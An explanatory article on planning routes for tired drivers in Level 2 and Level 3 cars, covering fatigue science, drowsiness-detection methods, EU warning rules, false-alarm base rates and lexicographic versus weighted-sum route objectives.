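# Fatigued drivers and automated route planning: handing control between a tired human and an autonomous system

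## What a tired driver can and cannot hand over to a car

A semi-autonomous vehicle drives itself on some roads or in some conditions and needs a human driver for the rest. The route therefore determines how much the human has to drive, and when. A route planner for tired drivers may favor roads that the car can drive itself, add a rest stop, or move the place where the driver has to take back control. This kind of planning draws on sleep research, driving simulator experiments and the mathematics of planning under uncertainty.

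Suppose a driver who got up at six in the morning starts for home at midnight. The car can drive the first 150 kilometres, which are motorway, but not the last 20, which are unlit country road and harder to drive. When the car reaches the exit, the driver has been awake for more than 19 hours, has had little to do for an hour and a half, and must now steer through bends in the dark. Another exit might leave only five kilometres of country road but require a detour. A stop at a service area might let the driver sleep first. Whether either option is better depends on what the driver has to do while the car is driving and on what kind of tiredness this is.

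### Three layers of driving

Drivers make decisions on three time scales. They choose a route, which may hold for hours. Along the route, they choose manoeuvres, such as overtaking or giving way, every few seconds or minutes. They also steer and brake continuously. Human-factors researchers call these levels strategic, tactical and operational.

A car can take over any one of these tasks and leave the rest to the driver. A satellite navigation unit only chooses the route. Lane-keeping combined with adaptive cruise control steers and keeps a distance from the car in front, while the human still decides where to go and when to overtake.

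The middle layer can change hands by degrees. Muslim, Itoh and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance*, put 40 people in a simulated car that drove itself at up to 60 km/h and came up behind a slow queue while the next lane ran free. They compared four designs:

- The car slowed down and left any lane change to the driver.
- The car advised the driver to take the wheel and change lanes, so that the machine picked the manoeuvre and the human carried it out.
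- The car offered to change lanes by itself if the driver pressed a button.
- The car displayed a notice that it would change lanes in six seconds, and the driver could press a button to stop it.

When the car needed permission to go ahead, nine in ten drivers gave it. When the car went ahead by default, about four in ten stepped in, and drivers trusted this design least. They complained that six seconds was too short to decide with faster traffic passing alongside. The test took place in daylight with no crash imminent, so if anything, the result understates the problem with the six-second design. A driver at the end of an 18-hour day would probably want longer.

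The layers also support each other. BMW's newer assistance system is meant to use the planned route to prepare manoeuvres, such as moving into the correct turning lane early, according to auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege*. The route layer can also help a tired driver by leading to a place to sleep, even in a car with no driving automation. There is some evidence that such places help. Macek (2026), in *Wake Up Call 2026 Update*, a review for the association of US state highway safety offices, cites a South Korean study of small extra rest areas between the large ones. The researchers attributed a 14% drop in motorway crashes caused by drowsy driving to these extra rest areas.

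### Levels 2 and 3

The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere). It sorts cars by the lower two layers only, so the level doesn't depend on who chose the route.

At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver constantly watches the road and deals with whatever the system misses. Muslim and colleagues write that with such a system switched on, "the driver is driving". At Level 3, conditional automation, the car also monitors the road, within set conditions. The driver may look away and do something else, but must resume driving when the car gives a takeover request. In Germany, the driver also hands over legal responsibility. A BMW driver who switched on the company's Level 3 system passed responsibility to the vehicle, and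 so to its manufacturer, as auto motor und sport explains.

Whether the driver has to watch the road is a better guide to the difference than whether the driver has to hold the wheel, because many Level 2 systems let the driver take both hands off. *GM takes self-driving competition to a new level* (Albergotti, 2025) describes how General Motors' Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, tracks the driver's gaze and switches off if the driver stops watching.

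In a Level 2 car, the person on the midnight motorway is still the driver for all 150 kilometres. The automation steers and controls the speed, but the driver must still pay attention, which is the part of the work that sleepiness damages most. A route planner makes a mistake if it sends a tired person the long way round because that route has more automated road, and then counts those kilometres as rest. It may even make things worse, since supervising a machine that seldom errs is dull and can itself make people sleepy.

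Lane-keeping and automatic braking may still catch the result of a lapse, such as a drift towards the verge, even though they don't prevent the lapse. Drivers also report relief. Albergotti, for example, drove 766 miles from San Francisco to Park City with Super Cruise and found the trip less taxing. That is believable, but it is one man's impression, and a driver who feels less taxed may still be unfit to notice a stopped lorry.

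On the motorway, the same driver can stop watching the road in a Level 3 car but can't go to sleep. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system on sale in the United States, allowed games and films on the central screen but no naps, and a camera checked that the driver could respond to a takeover request, according to Thubron, in *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles*. If the driver doesn't respond, a Level 3 car falls back on a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop in the lane or on the shoulder. A journey plan shouldn't rely on that manoeuvre, so it needs to consider what state the driver will be in when the Level 3 stretch ends.

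The driver could properly sleep only at Level 4, where the car handles everything within its operating area and needs no human standing by. Even then, the driver would have to be awake to drive any country roads outside that area.

### What fatigue does to driving

Fatigue here means reduced fitness to drive. Sleepiness, the tendency to fall asleep, is one part of it. *Fatigue in road traffic*, a summary from SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, separates sleep-related fatigue from task-related fatigue. Each has two main sources, and they affect drivers differently.

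Sleep loss slows reactions, weakens judgement and eventually causes microsleeps, lapses of up to 15 seconds in which the driver has no conscious control. At 80 km/h, a car travels 67 metres during a three-second lapse. Macek cites an experiment in which 17 to 19 hours without sleep impaired people at least as much as a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in much of Europe. The driver in the example has been awake for more than 17 hours before starting the engine.

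**Time of day** affects alertness even in someone who has slept enough. The body clock lowers it in the small hours and, more mildly, in the early afternoon. A driver short of sleep at two in the morning is less alert for both reasons.

Long periods of demanding driving, such as hours in dense traffic or heavy rain, wear down a driver's ability to concentrate, even if the driver isn't sleepy. The driver begins to skip things like mirror checks.

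**Monotony** lets a driver's attention wander, sometimes quite early in a trip, because too little happens on an empty, straight road to hold it. Monotony also exposes sleepiness that a busier road would have masked.

Many of the effects of fatigue look similar from outside the car. Tired drivers react later and less appropriately, make more steering movements, and vary more in speed and following distance. SWOV adds that they become irritable, which changes how they treat other traffic.

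A break from driving helps with fatigue from long effort, and a change of activity helps with fatigue from monotony, but neither makes up for lost sleep. Macek reports a 2025 study in which drowsy drivers who took breaks drove better for a limited time afterwards, and for longer if they had also had caffeine. An hour and a half of Level 3 driving on a motorway is, at best, a break of this sort. It could greatly help someone worn out by six hours in traffic, but for someone who has been awake since six in the morning, it mostly adds to the time awake. A route planner therefore needs to account for the kind of fatigue as well as the amount, though estimating them is a separate problem.

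Tired drivers are unreliable judges of when to stop. According to SWOV, most recognise the signs of fatigue but keep driving, and try opening a window or talking to a passenger when a nap would work better.

### How many drivers, how many crashes

About 61% of adult drivers in the United States, some 145 million people, have driven while drowsy at least once, and nearly 35 million do so at least monthly, according to the National Sleep Foundation's *Drowsy Driving Prevention 2026* (2026). The same report states that roughly 40% of adult drivers don't recognise basic warning signs such as nodding or drifting out of lane. EconoTimes' *NSF Estimates 61% of U.S. Adult Drivers Have Driven While Drowsy* (2026) clarifies that the 40% applies to each sign separately, so four in ten drivers wouldn't necessarily miss all of them. It also notes that the report's appendix lists surveys from the autumns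 of 2024 and 2025 but none from 2026.

Estimates of how many people drive while drowsy depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a poll of 2,007 adults for the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM, 2025), 41% said they had at some point felt so sleepy at the wheel that it affected their ability to drive safely. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, asks each year only whether people have struggled to keep their eyes open while driving in the past 30 days. In 2023, 19.5% said they had, down from a peak of 31.8% in 2011. The monthly figures matter more for planning, because almost anyone who drives for forty years will at least once be too sleepy to drive safely.

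Estimates of crash deaths differ far more, by a factor of ten. US police attributed 633 deaths in 2023 to drowsy driving. The AAA Foundation applied a statistical model built from in-depth crash investigations to the national records, and estimated that 17.6% of fatal crashes from 2017 to 2021 involved a drowsy driver. Macek calculates that the same share in 2023 would mean 6,326 deaths.

The gap exists mostly because police officers have little way to detect sleepiness after a crash. A breath test detects alcohol, but there is no roadside test for sleepiness, and a surviving driver is wide awake by the time anyone arrives. States also give officers different instructions for recording it. Macek thinks the modelled figure is probably the best available for fatal crashes, and that seems right. But she describes the 6,326 deaths as "caused by" drowsy driving, while the model counts crashes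 that *involved* a drowsy driver, some of which would have happened even if the driver had been alert.

Researchers have observed less serious crashes directly. Between 2010 and 2013, more than 3,500 American volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras, and researchers later studied the drivers' eyes in the minutes before 701 crashes. About 9% of all the crashes, and 10.8% of those serious enough to report to the police, involved a drowsy driver. In ordinary driving the share was 1.57%. Comparing these shares is a crude method, but it suggests that drowsy drivers have several times the normal risk of crashing. SWOV, by contrast, cites a pooled analysis of 14 studies that found only a 29% increase in risk for fatigued drivers. The most likely explanation is that "fatigued" covers everyone from the slightly weary to the nearly asleep, while the camera study counted people whose eyes were already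 closing.

### What is on sale in late 2026

Over the past year, BMW and Mercedes-Benz have both left Level 3 out of their updated flagships. Both had sold it in Germany, and Mercedes had also sold it in the United States, where its Drive Pilot was the only Level 3 product available to drivers, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. The limits in the table come from that article, BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026) and *BMW 7 Series Facelift Losing Level 3 Autonomous Driving Tech* (2026), and the Czech magazine Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*.

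| System | May the driver look away? | Top speed | Where and when | Offered on the updated flagship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Yes | 60 km/h | Approved German motorways; no roadworks, rain or wintry cold | No |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany | Yes | 95 km/h (60 at launch) | Motorways, within set conditions | No |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, US | Yes | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Parts of California and Nevada, in clear daylight | No |
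| BMW Highway Assistant (Level 2) | No | 130 km/h | Approved motorways in nine European countries | Planned successor to Level 3 |

None of these Level 3 systems suited the midnight journey very well. A system limited to 60 km/h is meant for traffic jams, and a motorway at midnight is usually clear. The American version of Drive Pilot didn't work after dark. Only the later German version, with its limit of 95 km/h, came close to ordinary motorway driving.

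The makers give commercial reasons. BMW told reporters in March that demand was still too low to be profitable. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that the company's position was the same in November, though it is still developing the technology. Accounts of Mercedes's plans conflict. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the company will skip Level 3 and move to Level 4 some time after 2030. Auto.cz cites statements from June and October that a new Level 3 version, usable at up to 130 km/h, is still in development, with no launch date.

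General Motors and Ford have promised eyes-off motorway driving in the United States for 2028, while Stellantis has shelved its programme, according to TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026), a Reuters report. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" works on city streets as well as motorways, but it is a Level 2 system and the driver must keep watching the road. On 13 November, Tesla invited selected customers to buy its Cybercab for personal use, subject to regulatory approval. Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants To Sell You A Cybercab* (2026) harshly criticises the offer because US regulators are still examining whether a car without a steering wheel may be sold. If they allow it, a tired owner would have no controls to take over, and the remaining, simpler problem would be where the car can go.

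Level 2 is spreading to more kinds of road. BMW plans to extend its system to give drivers more help on city and country roads in Germany from 2027 (Chilton, 2026, *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year*). The last 20 kilometres of the journey home may then be partly automated too, but the driver will still have to watch the road throughout.

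## Estimating how tired the driver is

Software can infer how sleepy a driver is from how they steer, how far their eyelids have dropped or how evenly their heart beats. For a route planner, the inference also has to work while the car is driving itself, when several of the common signals stop working or change their meaning.

### The scale behind the scores

Developers often check their detectors against the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9. In the version prescribed by the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), 7 means sleepy but making no effort to stay awake, 8 means making some effort, and 9 means "fighting sleep". During a test drive, the driver gives a rating about every five minutes.

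The KSS is cheap and needs no equipment. But it relies on a sleepy person's judgement, and answering a question every five minutes may wake the driver up a little. Optalert's *How to Validate a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* argues that the KSS is the wrong measure to validate against. Optalert has an interest in this claim because it sells a rival method based on the eyelids, but independent evidence also supports it.

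### Steering and lane position

An alert driver makes many tiny steering corrections, while a drowsy one makes fewer, lets the car drift, and then corrects with a large, fast movement. A camera that reads the lane markings can track the drift. The usual measure is the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane, which increases as the car weaves more. *Long-term effects of daylight saving time on driving fatigue* divides a 50-minute simulated motorway drive into ten five-minute blocks and calculates this measure for each. At 130 km/h, a car covers almost 11 kilometres in five minutes.

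Estimating tiredness from how much the vehicle weaves requires a fairly steady road with visible markings. City driving involves so much turning and braking that the weaving pattern disappears, and bends or gusty crosswinds can cause weaving even when the driver is alert.

Automation causes a bigger problem because once the car steers itself, at Level 2 or Level 3, its lane position reflects how well the lane-keeping software works, not how tired the driver is. On the midnight journey, a system that relies on steering would have no useful data throughout the 150 kilometres of motorway, when the planner has to decide where the driver should take over.

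### Eyelids, gaze and head position

A camera facing the driver keeps working while the car steers. The best-known eyelid measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time for which the eyes are closed:

PERCLOS = (video frames with eyes closed ÷ all frames) × 100

PERCLOS is the percentage of time that a driver's eyes are closed. An eye counts as closed when the lid covers a set share of the pupil. Researchers have used thresholds of 50%, 70% and 80%, and the 80% threshold tracks fatigue most closely, according to *A Novel Neural Network Model Based on Real Mountain Road Data*. If a camera records 1,800 frames in a minute, at 30 a second, and the eyes are closed in 540 of them, PERCLOS is 30%.

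*Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents*, a simulator study of people with and without serious sleep apnoea, used that threshold and also counted any single eye closure of two seconds or more as drowsiness. Drowsiness measured this way was associated with accidents in the simulator, but the drivers' own ratings of their sleepiness were not.

*Mind the road*, which compared manual with partly automated driving in a simulator, also found a mismatch between eyelid measurements and self-ratings. PERCLOS rose over time in both conditions and was higher when the car did part of the driving, but drivers didn't report feeling significantly sleepier. These drivers had slept normally. A planner therefore can't assume that a rested driver will stay alert during a long automated stretch, or will notice becoming less alert.

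The same camera can track where the driver is looking and whether the head nods or sinks. At Level 3, where the driver may be watching a film, gaze is a much weaker sign of fitness to drive than at Level 2. Even the eyelids are harder to interpret, because people lower them when they look down at a phone.

Cameras also work less well in poor light, or when drivers wear glasses or turn their heads. Wu, Nartey and colleagues (2026) reviewed 85 studies, most from 2021 to 2025, in *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving*. They cite a video system that detected drowsiness with 95.3% accuracy, and an infrared system that identified where drivers were looking with 73.1% to 83.1% accuracy, depending on the time of day and whether they wore glasses. Salas Yupanqui, Llanque Tipo and colleagues (2026) examined 33 camera-based detectors in *Accuracy–latency trade-offs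 and absent embedded validation in deep learning driver drowsiness detection* and found that nobody had tested any of them on the kind of computer used in cars. They worry about processing speed, but for a route planner, a camera that works badly at night would be a much more serious problem than a delay of a few seconds.

### Heart rate

The gaps between heartbeats vary slightly, and the variation changes as the nervous system moves from alertness towards sleep. Software calculates measures of this variation, known collectively as heart-rate variability, from a few minutes of heartbeats, and a classifier uses them to assign a label such as "rested" or "tired". The signal is available whether the human or the autonomous system is steering.

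In *Tracking Vigilance While Driving*, Elber Duverger, Moser and colleagues (2026) kept 12 healthy young adults awake for 30 hours under unusually strict control, seated in dim light, with a snack every hour and a simulated drive every two hours. Their classifiers distinguished the first drive from the last with an average accuracy above 85%, even for a person whose data was not used in training.

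However, they left out all the drives in between because those fell in the transition from alert to tired. By the last drive, participants had been awake for at least 22 hours. The driver who reaches the motorway exit after 19 and a half hours awake may well be in that transition, where a planner most needs help.

The results are weaker with milder sleep loss. *Predicting driver fatigue using HRV measures and machine learning* (Puspasari, Rus and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 students in a simulator, once after at least seven hours of sleep and once after four hours or less. The best model reached 77% accuracy. Short sleep clearly raised the students' ratings of sleepiness and fatigue but had no significant effect on most of the heart measures, which responded more to time spent driving. So self-ratings can also pick up something that a sensor misses. The paper should be read with some caution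 because its table for the normal-sleep condition shows both the gaps between heartbeats and the heart rate falling from session to session. Shorter gaps mean a faster heart rate, so one of those rows must be wrong.

Accuracy also falls when a detector has to distinguish more levels of drowsiness. *Innovative Driver Monitoring Systems and On-Board-Vehicle Devices in a Smart-Road Scenario* describes a simulator test with 30 people in which heart and breathing data gave 91% accuracy for three levels but only 67% for five.

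It is hard to tell from a driver's heartbeat whether they are relaxed or sleepy, and automated driving encourages both. *Analysis of Physiological Parameters and Driver Posture for Prevention of Road Accidents* reports that Ahlström and colleagues tried to use heart rate to adapt driving and rest times to automated driving. They trained software on daytime data from 100 drivers to distinguish driving from relaxing behind the wheel of a parked car, and it worked better when they fitted it to the individual. The experiment didn't require drivers to be short of sleep, so it can't show whether a relaxed driver is also recovering.

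### Hours awake and time of day

The time of day and the driver's recent sleep are the only information available before the journey starts. Puspasari and colleagues cite research in which drivers with less than four hours of sleep had 11.5 times the odds of crashing. A planner can calculate a fatigue score from hours awake, hours slept and time of day without observing the driver, and the score remains available while the car is steering itself.

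The car has a clock but no record of when the driver got up. It would have to get that from the driver or from a watch that tracks sleep. Drivers may answer wrongly, and a watch can record lying still as sleep. Even correct hours only give an estimate of how tired an average person would be. They don't account for a driver who had two coffees at ten o'clock or who copes unusually badly with short nights.

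### How far to trust the accuracy figures

Wu and colleagues set out to review research on drivers in Level 3 cars, but only 12 of the 85 studies they included dealt directly with Level 3. Another 49 used substitute tasks with similar demands on attention. The reviewers saw a high risk of bias in more than a third of the studies from the choice of participants, who were mostly young and university-educated.

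They also say that no standard public dataset exists for realistic Level 3 takeovers. Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2023), in *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers*, had already published recordings of 346 people from six simulator experiments. Five of these simulated Level 3, and one included sleep deprivation. The recordings partly fill the gap, but they do not show how well a detector trained on such data would work in a real car at night.

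Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a drowsiness detector. If a driver is drowsy 5% of the time, a device that never gives an alarm is right 95% of the time. Sensitivity, the share of drowsy periods that the detector catches, and the false-alarm rate, the share of periods when the driver is alert but the alarm goes off, are more useful. Only 28% of the studies in the review reported sensitivity.

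### What EU law requires

The European Union requires two warnings in new cars, one for drowsiness and one for distraction. The start dates below come from the Hungarian motoring site Vezess. The distraction limits come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), which contain the technical rules for what became Regulation 2023/2590.

| | Drowsiness warning | Distraction warning |
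|---|---|---|
| Must warn when | The driver reaches KSS 8 (a warning at 7 is optional) | The driver looks down into the cabin for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more |
| Usual signal | Steering or lane position | Gaze |
| Switches itself on | Above 70 km/h | Above 20 km/h |
| Test | At least 10 people who become drowsy | Spot check with at least one person looking at set points |
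| Compulsory in all new cars | Since 2024 | Since 7 July 2026 |

The drowsiness test has a low pass mark. The manufacturer calculates the share of drowsy episodes the system detects for each participant, and the average must exceed 40%, or 35% in a test on an open road. In a simulator test of ten people with one drowsy episode each, a system that misses five of the ten episodes passes. Alternatively, the manufacturer can show that the lower end of the 90% confidence interval is above 20%, or 17.5% on an open road. The European Commission says it wanted attainable limits because the technology was still fairly immature.

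The regulation sets no numerical limit on false alarms. It requires manufacturers to "avoid or minimise" errors, but the pass mark counts only the drowsy episodes. A system that buzzed every few minutes could meet the pass mark, although an inspector reading the documents would presumably object. The test is also lenient, since it counts a warning as correct if the driver's rating is 7 or more either just before or just after it.

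The distraction warning deals with a different problem from sleepiness. A driver who looks up from a phone is attentive again within seconds, whereas Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, defines impairments such as sleepiness as needing recovery time away from driving. Larkin (2026) explains in *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning Systems Now Mandatory Across All New EU Vehicles* that carmakers typically need a sensor that follows the head and eyes, because steering data can't reliably show where a driver is looking. Most new European cars should therefore now have hardware that could also measure eyelid closure. The distraction rule doesn't require carmakers to use it for that, and a driver who nods off while facing the windscreen may not set off the warning.

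Manufacturers may switch the distraction warning off while automation is driving if the automation has suitable driver monitoring. For cars with automated lane keeping, Wu and colleagues point to UN Regulation 157, which requires a system that recognises whether the driver is present and available to take over. Neither EU warning may use biometric data to identify the driver. This makes it harder to tailor a detector to an individual, though a driver could still choose a personal profile by hand.

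### Why many alarms are false

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a driver is drowsy for 5% of driving time. The detector catches 80% of drowsy minutes and gives a false alarm in 5% of alert ones. Over 1,000 minutes:

- The driver is drowsy for 50 minutes, and the detector gives an alarm in 40 of them.
- The driver is alert for 950 minutes, and the detector gives an alarm in 47.5 of them.
- Of the 87.5 minutes with an alarm, 40 are correct, or about 46%.

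More than half the alarms are false, although the detector is twice as sensitive as EU law requires. Drivers are alert far more often than they are drowsy, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. In the American camera study, drivers were drowsy for 1.57% of ordinary driving time. At that rate, only about one alarm in five would be correct.

A false alarm that only sounds a chime briefly irritates the driver, but one that changes the car's route may add 20 minutes to the trip. After that, a driver who feels wide awake will probably cancel the next change without reading it. A single alarm therefore justifies checking further or offering a stop, but not rerouting the car.

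After a first alarm, a different kind of signal, such as hours awake, adds more information than a second alarm. If the errors were independent, a second alarm would raise the probability of drowsiness from 46% to 93%. But the cause of a false alarm, such as glasses or a habit of squinting, is usually still there a minute later and can trigger another.

The hours matter because they change the starting probability. If someone who has been awake since 6 a.m. has a 40% chance of being drowsy at 1 a.m. (again an invented figure), an alarm from the same detector raises it to 91%. Without an alarm, the chance is still 12%. At midday after a good night's sleep, the chance without an alarm would be much lower.

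### Forecasting the next hour

A detector estimates how tired the driver is now, but the planner needs a forecast for the exit 90 minutes away and for every other place where a takeover could happen. At midnight the driver may honestly report a tiredness rating of 6 and show no sign of drowsiness. If the planner waits for an alarm, the car may have passed the last service area by the time it sounds.

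The forecast should also be a probability. A 20-minute detour may be worthwhile if the driver has a 60% chance of being drowsy at the nearer exit, but probably not if the chance is 5%. A detector that only outputs "yes" or "no" could output "no" in both cases. Probabilities let the planner compare exits and account for uncertainty.

Sleep researchers already have models that can supply the slow part of such a forecast. Many of them build on the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. In this model, one process is a pressure to sleep, which builds up while a person is awake, quickly at first and then more slowly:

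S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t/τ)

Here *t* is the time since waking, S₀ is the sleep pressure left over at waking, and τ sets how fast the pressure builds. The other process is the daily rhythm of the body clock. Expected sleepiness depends on the difference between the two. Between midnight and half past one, the pressure is still rising while the clock's support for alertness is falling. Åkerstedt and Folkard's three-process model adds grogginess after waking, which matters if the plan includes a nap. Airlines use models of this family to check crew rosters.

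These models describe an average person and depend on a truthful report of when the driver woke up. They also leave out the effects of the drive itself, although *Mind the road* suggests that time spent in partly automated driving affects how tired the driver is. A planner could start with the model's fatigue curve, raise it for a long monotonous stretch, and correct it as camera readings come in. It would have to attach more uncertainty to its estimate for the exit at half past one than to its estimate for the next ten minutes.

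Machine learning is another way to estimate tiredness. Wu and colleagues describe a system that used blinks, seat posture and thermal comfort to predict drowsiness with 83% accuracy, which is encouraging because the test took place on a real motorway rather than in a simulator. But a prediction five minutes ahead would only help the car choose the next lay-by. To compare exits, a route planner needs data on how quickly accuracy falls as the system predicts further ahead.

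### When the estimate is wrong

Overestimating a driver's fatigue leads to pointless detours and stops, and drivers then stop believing the estimates. Vezess notes that many drivers already find the beeping and flashing in new cars annoying. EU law lets drivers mute drowsiness warnings, which normally return the next time they start the car. A driver who mutes them after three false alarms at noon may still be driving without them after dark.

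If the system underestimates how tired the driver is, the error has no visible effect while the car drives itself. In a Level 2 car, it shows when the automation meets something it can't handle, such as a stopped lorry, and the driver brakes late or not at all. In a Level 3 car, it shows at the takeover request, when the driver may not respond, or may take the wheel and then drift and overcorrect on the first bends.

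By then the driver is steering again, so a system based on steering could in principle detect the mistake. But the last 20 kilometres of the midnight journey are on a country road and take 17 minutes at 70 km/h, so the system might not have enough time or the right kind of road. The compulsory drowsiness warning only has to switch on above 70 km/h, may take almost five minutes to start monitoring, and only has to work on multi-lane divided roads with visible markings. Some systems must also first learn how the driver normally steers, so the official test ignores up to 30 minutes of results.

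## Stating what the route planner should prefer

Even with a perfect forecast of the driver's fatigue, the planner can't choose an exit without a rule for how much extra travel is worth accepting to spare a tired person some driving. A designer has to write that rule in advance, and small details in it matter a great deal. In the example below, one minute of leeway shortens the journey by 40 minutes.

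### What to count

An objective is a quantity that the planner tries to minimize or maximize. For a tired driver, the main candidates are arrival time, minutes of manual driving while tired, the number of takeovers, and the amount of rest.

Which minutes count as manual driving depends on the car's level of automation. In a Level 3 car, only the minutes when the human drives count. In a Level 2 car, minutes spent supervising the system also count, perhaps at a reduced rate because lane-keeping catches some lapses.

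The route planner should count takeovers separately from minutes of manual driving, because each takeover requires a drowsy person to take charge of a moving car. Eight minutes of manual driving requires one takeover if it is continuous and four if it is split into four stretches.

It makes more sense to treat a rest stop as an action that takes time and changes the driver's condition than to include rest in the list of preferences. Drivers don't value stops for their own sake, and a planner that rewarded each minute of rest would keep adding them.

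### A ranking that changes with the driver

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) proposed ranking the objectives and letting the ranking depend on how tired the driver is. The method starts from a strict ranking, in which a lower objective counts only among the options that satisfy the higher ones. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are equal. A higher objective may also have slack, the amount it may fall short of its best value so that a lower one can improve.

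For a semi-autonomous car, their rule is:

- When the driver is alert, travel time comes first, with some slack that the planner can use to include more autonomy-capable road.
- When the driver is tired, autonomy-capable roads come first, with no slack.

They tried the rule on street maps of ten American cities. At each intersection, the planner chooses the next road and whether to switch the automation on, which it can do only where the speed limit is at least 30 mph. The time penalty is the number of seconds on each road plus five for lights and turns. The fatigue penalty also grows with time while a tired person is driving manually, and is tiny otherwise. Alert drivers had ten seconds of slack for the trip. In Boston, the planner sent an alert driver along the more direct streets and a tired one along a longer route with the automation on.

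The driver model is very simple. The driver is either attentive or tired, and an attentive driver becomes tired with a probability of 0.1 at each step. After seven steps the driver is more likely to be tired than not, whether those steps took three minutes in a city or an hour on a motorway. That is acceptable for testing an algorithm, but a real planner would need a realistic fatigue forecast. The model also treats automated travel as almost free of fatigue, which suits Level 3 much better than Level 2.

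### Four routes

Suppose a Level 3 car can reach the driver's home by four routes. The numbers are invented, and for now the driver's fatigue stays constant throughout the trip. The last two columns are for the weighted sums discussed later.

| Route | Total minutes | Manual minutes | Total + 0.5 × manual | Total + 5 × manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 60 | 240 |
| B | 42 | 25 | 54.5 | 167 |
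| C | 55 | 8 | 59 | 95 |
| D | 95 | 7 | 98.5 | 130 |

For an alert driver, the planner puts time first, and the best possible time is 40 minutes. With three minutes of slack, it can accept any route of up to 43 minutes, which leaves A and B. B has less manual driving, so the planner chooses B.

For a tired driver, the planner ranks routes by manual minutes first. With no slack, it chooses D, which has the fewest at 7. Compared with C, D saves one minute at the wheel but makes the trip 40 minutes longer, so the driver gets to bed later. With one minute of slack, C also qualifies, and the planner chooses it because it is faster.

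In a Level 2 car, the same rule for tired drivers can select A. The driver has to supervise the automation, so every minute of the trip is included, and the totals to compare are 40, 42, 55 and 95. If the designer counts a supervised minute as half a manual one, the rule selects C again, with a weighted total of 31.5. Giving supervised minutes much less weight is hard to justify, though, because *Mind the road* reports signs of drowsiness during partly automated driving.

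### Choosing the slack

Choosing the slack takes most of the judgement in this rule. The slack should be at least as large as the forecast error. No traffic forecast can reliably distinguish seven minutes of manual driving from eight an hour ahead, but a planner with no slack will accept any delay to save that predicted minute of manual driving.

Too much slack wastes time, because the planner will use all of it even for a trivial gain. If another route took 43 minutes, with 24.9 of them manual, the planner would choose it over B for an alert driver, adding a minute to the trip to avoid six seconds of manual driving.

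Slack also means that a small change to a route can cause a large change in the recommended trip. Suppose roadworks turn another half minute of C into manual driving. C now has 8.5 manual minutes, which is outside the one-minute slack, so the planner recommends D instead, making the trip 40 minutes longer.

The effect of a fixed amount of time also depends on the length of the trip. Ten seconds may be enough to change the route across a city centre, but will hardly ever matter on a six-hour drive. A percentage of the travel time would scale better, though five percent of six hours is 18 minutes, which some drivers would refuse.

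### Weighted sums

The usual alternative to a ranking is to add the objectives together:

cost = total minutes + w × manual minutes

The planner chooses the route with the lowest cost. The weight w is how many extra minutes of travel the designer would accept to avoid one minute of manual driving. As the table shows, the planner chooses route B when w = 0.5 and route C when w = 5. It chooses route D only if w is above 40.

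This method makes the exchange rate visible, so people can argue about it. A designer who wrote down w = 45 would probably notice that something was wrong, whereas "no slack" just sounds careful. A small increase in manual time also doesn't push the planner onto a much worse route. When the roadworks add half a manual minute to C, its cost at w = 5 rises from 95 to 97.5, still far below D's 130. The planner switches routes only when their costs are about equal, so it loses little by its own measure.

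Wray and colleagues object that weights are hard to choose because there are often many defensible compromises and no clear way to prefer one. That seems fair, but slack is hard to choose for the same reason. They also raise a mathematical objection, which is stronger.

### What fixed weights can miss

In the example, the ranking gives B to an alert driver and, with no slack, D to a tired one. B requires w to be between about 0.13 and 0.76, while D requires w to be more than 40, so no single weight produces both choices.

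Proposition 6 in the 2015 paper is a general result of this kind. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The proposition states that there may be no fixed set of weights that produces the best policy under a conditional ranking. The proof uses two objectives, whose weights add to 1, and two pairs of situations. In each situation, the planner can stay or move to the other situation in the pair.

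In the first pair of situations, a weight below 1/3 on objective 1 makes the planner leave one situation, and a weight above 1/3 makes it leave the other. It can stay in both only if the weight is exactly 1/3 and a suitable rule breaks the tie. The critical weight in the second pair is 2/3, so no single weight can keep the planner in place in all four situations. The conditional ranking does so by putting objective 1 first in one situation of each pair and objective 2 first in the other.

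Proposition 6 does not cover weights that change with the driver's state, because its proof assumes that the weights are the same everywhere. A designer can use w = 0.5 for alert drivers and w = 50 for tired ones, which gives B and D. Changing the weights also works in the proof's own example. If the planner puts nearly all the weight on whichever objective ranks first in each situation and then compares the forecast totals, it stays in all four.

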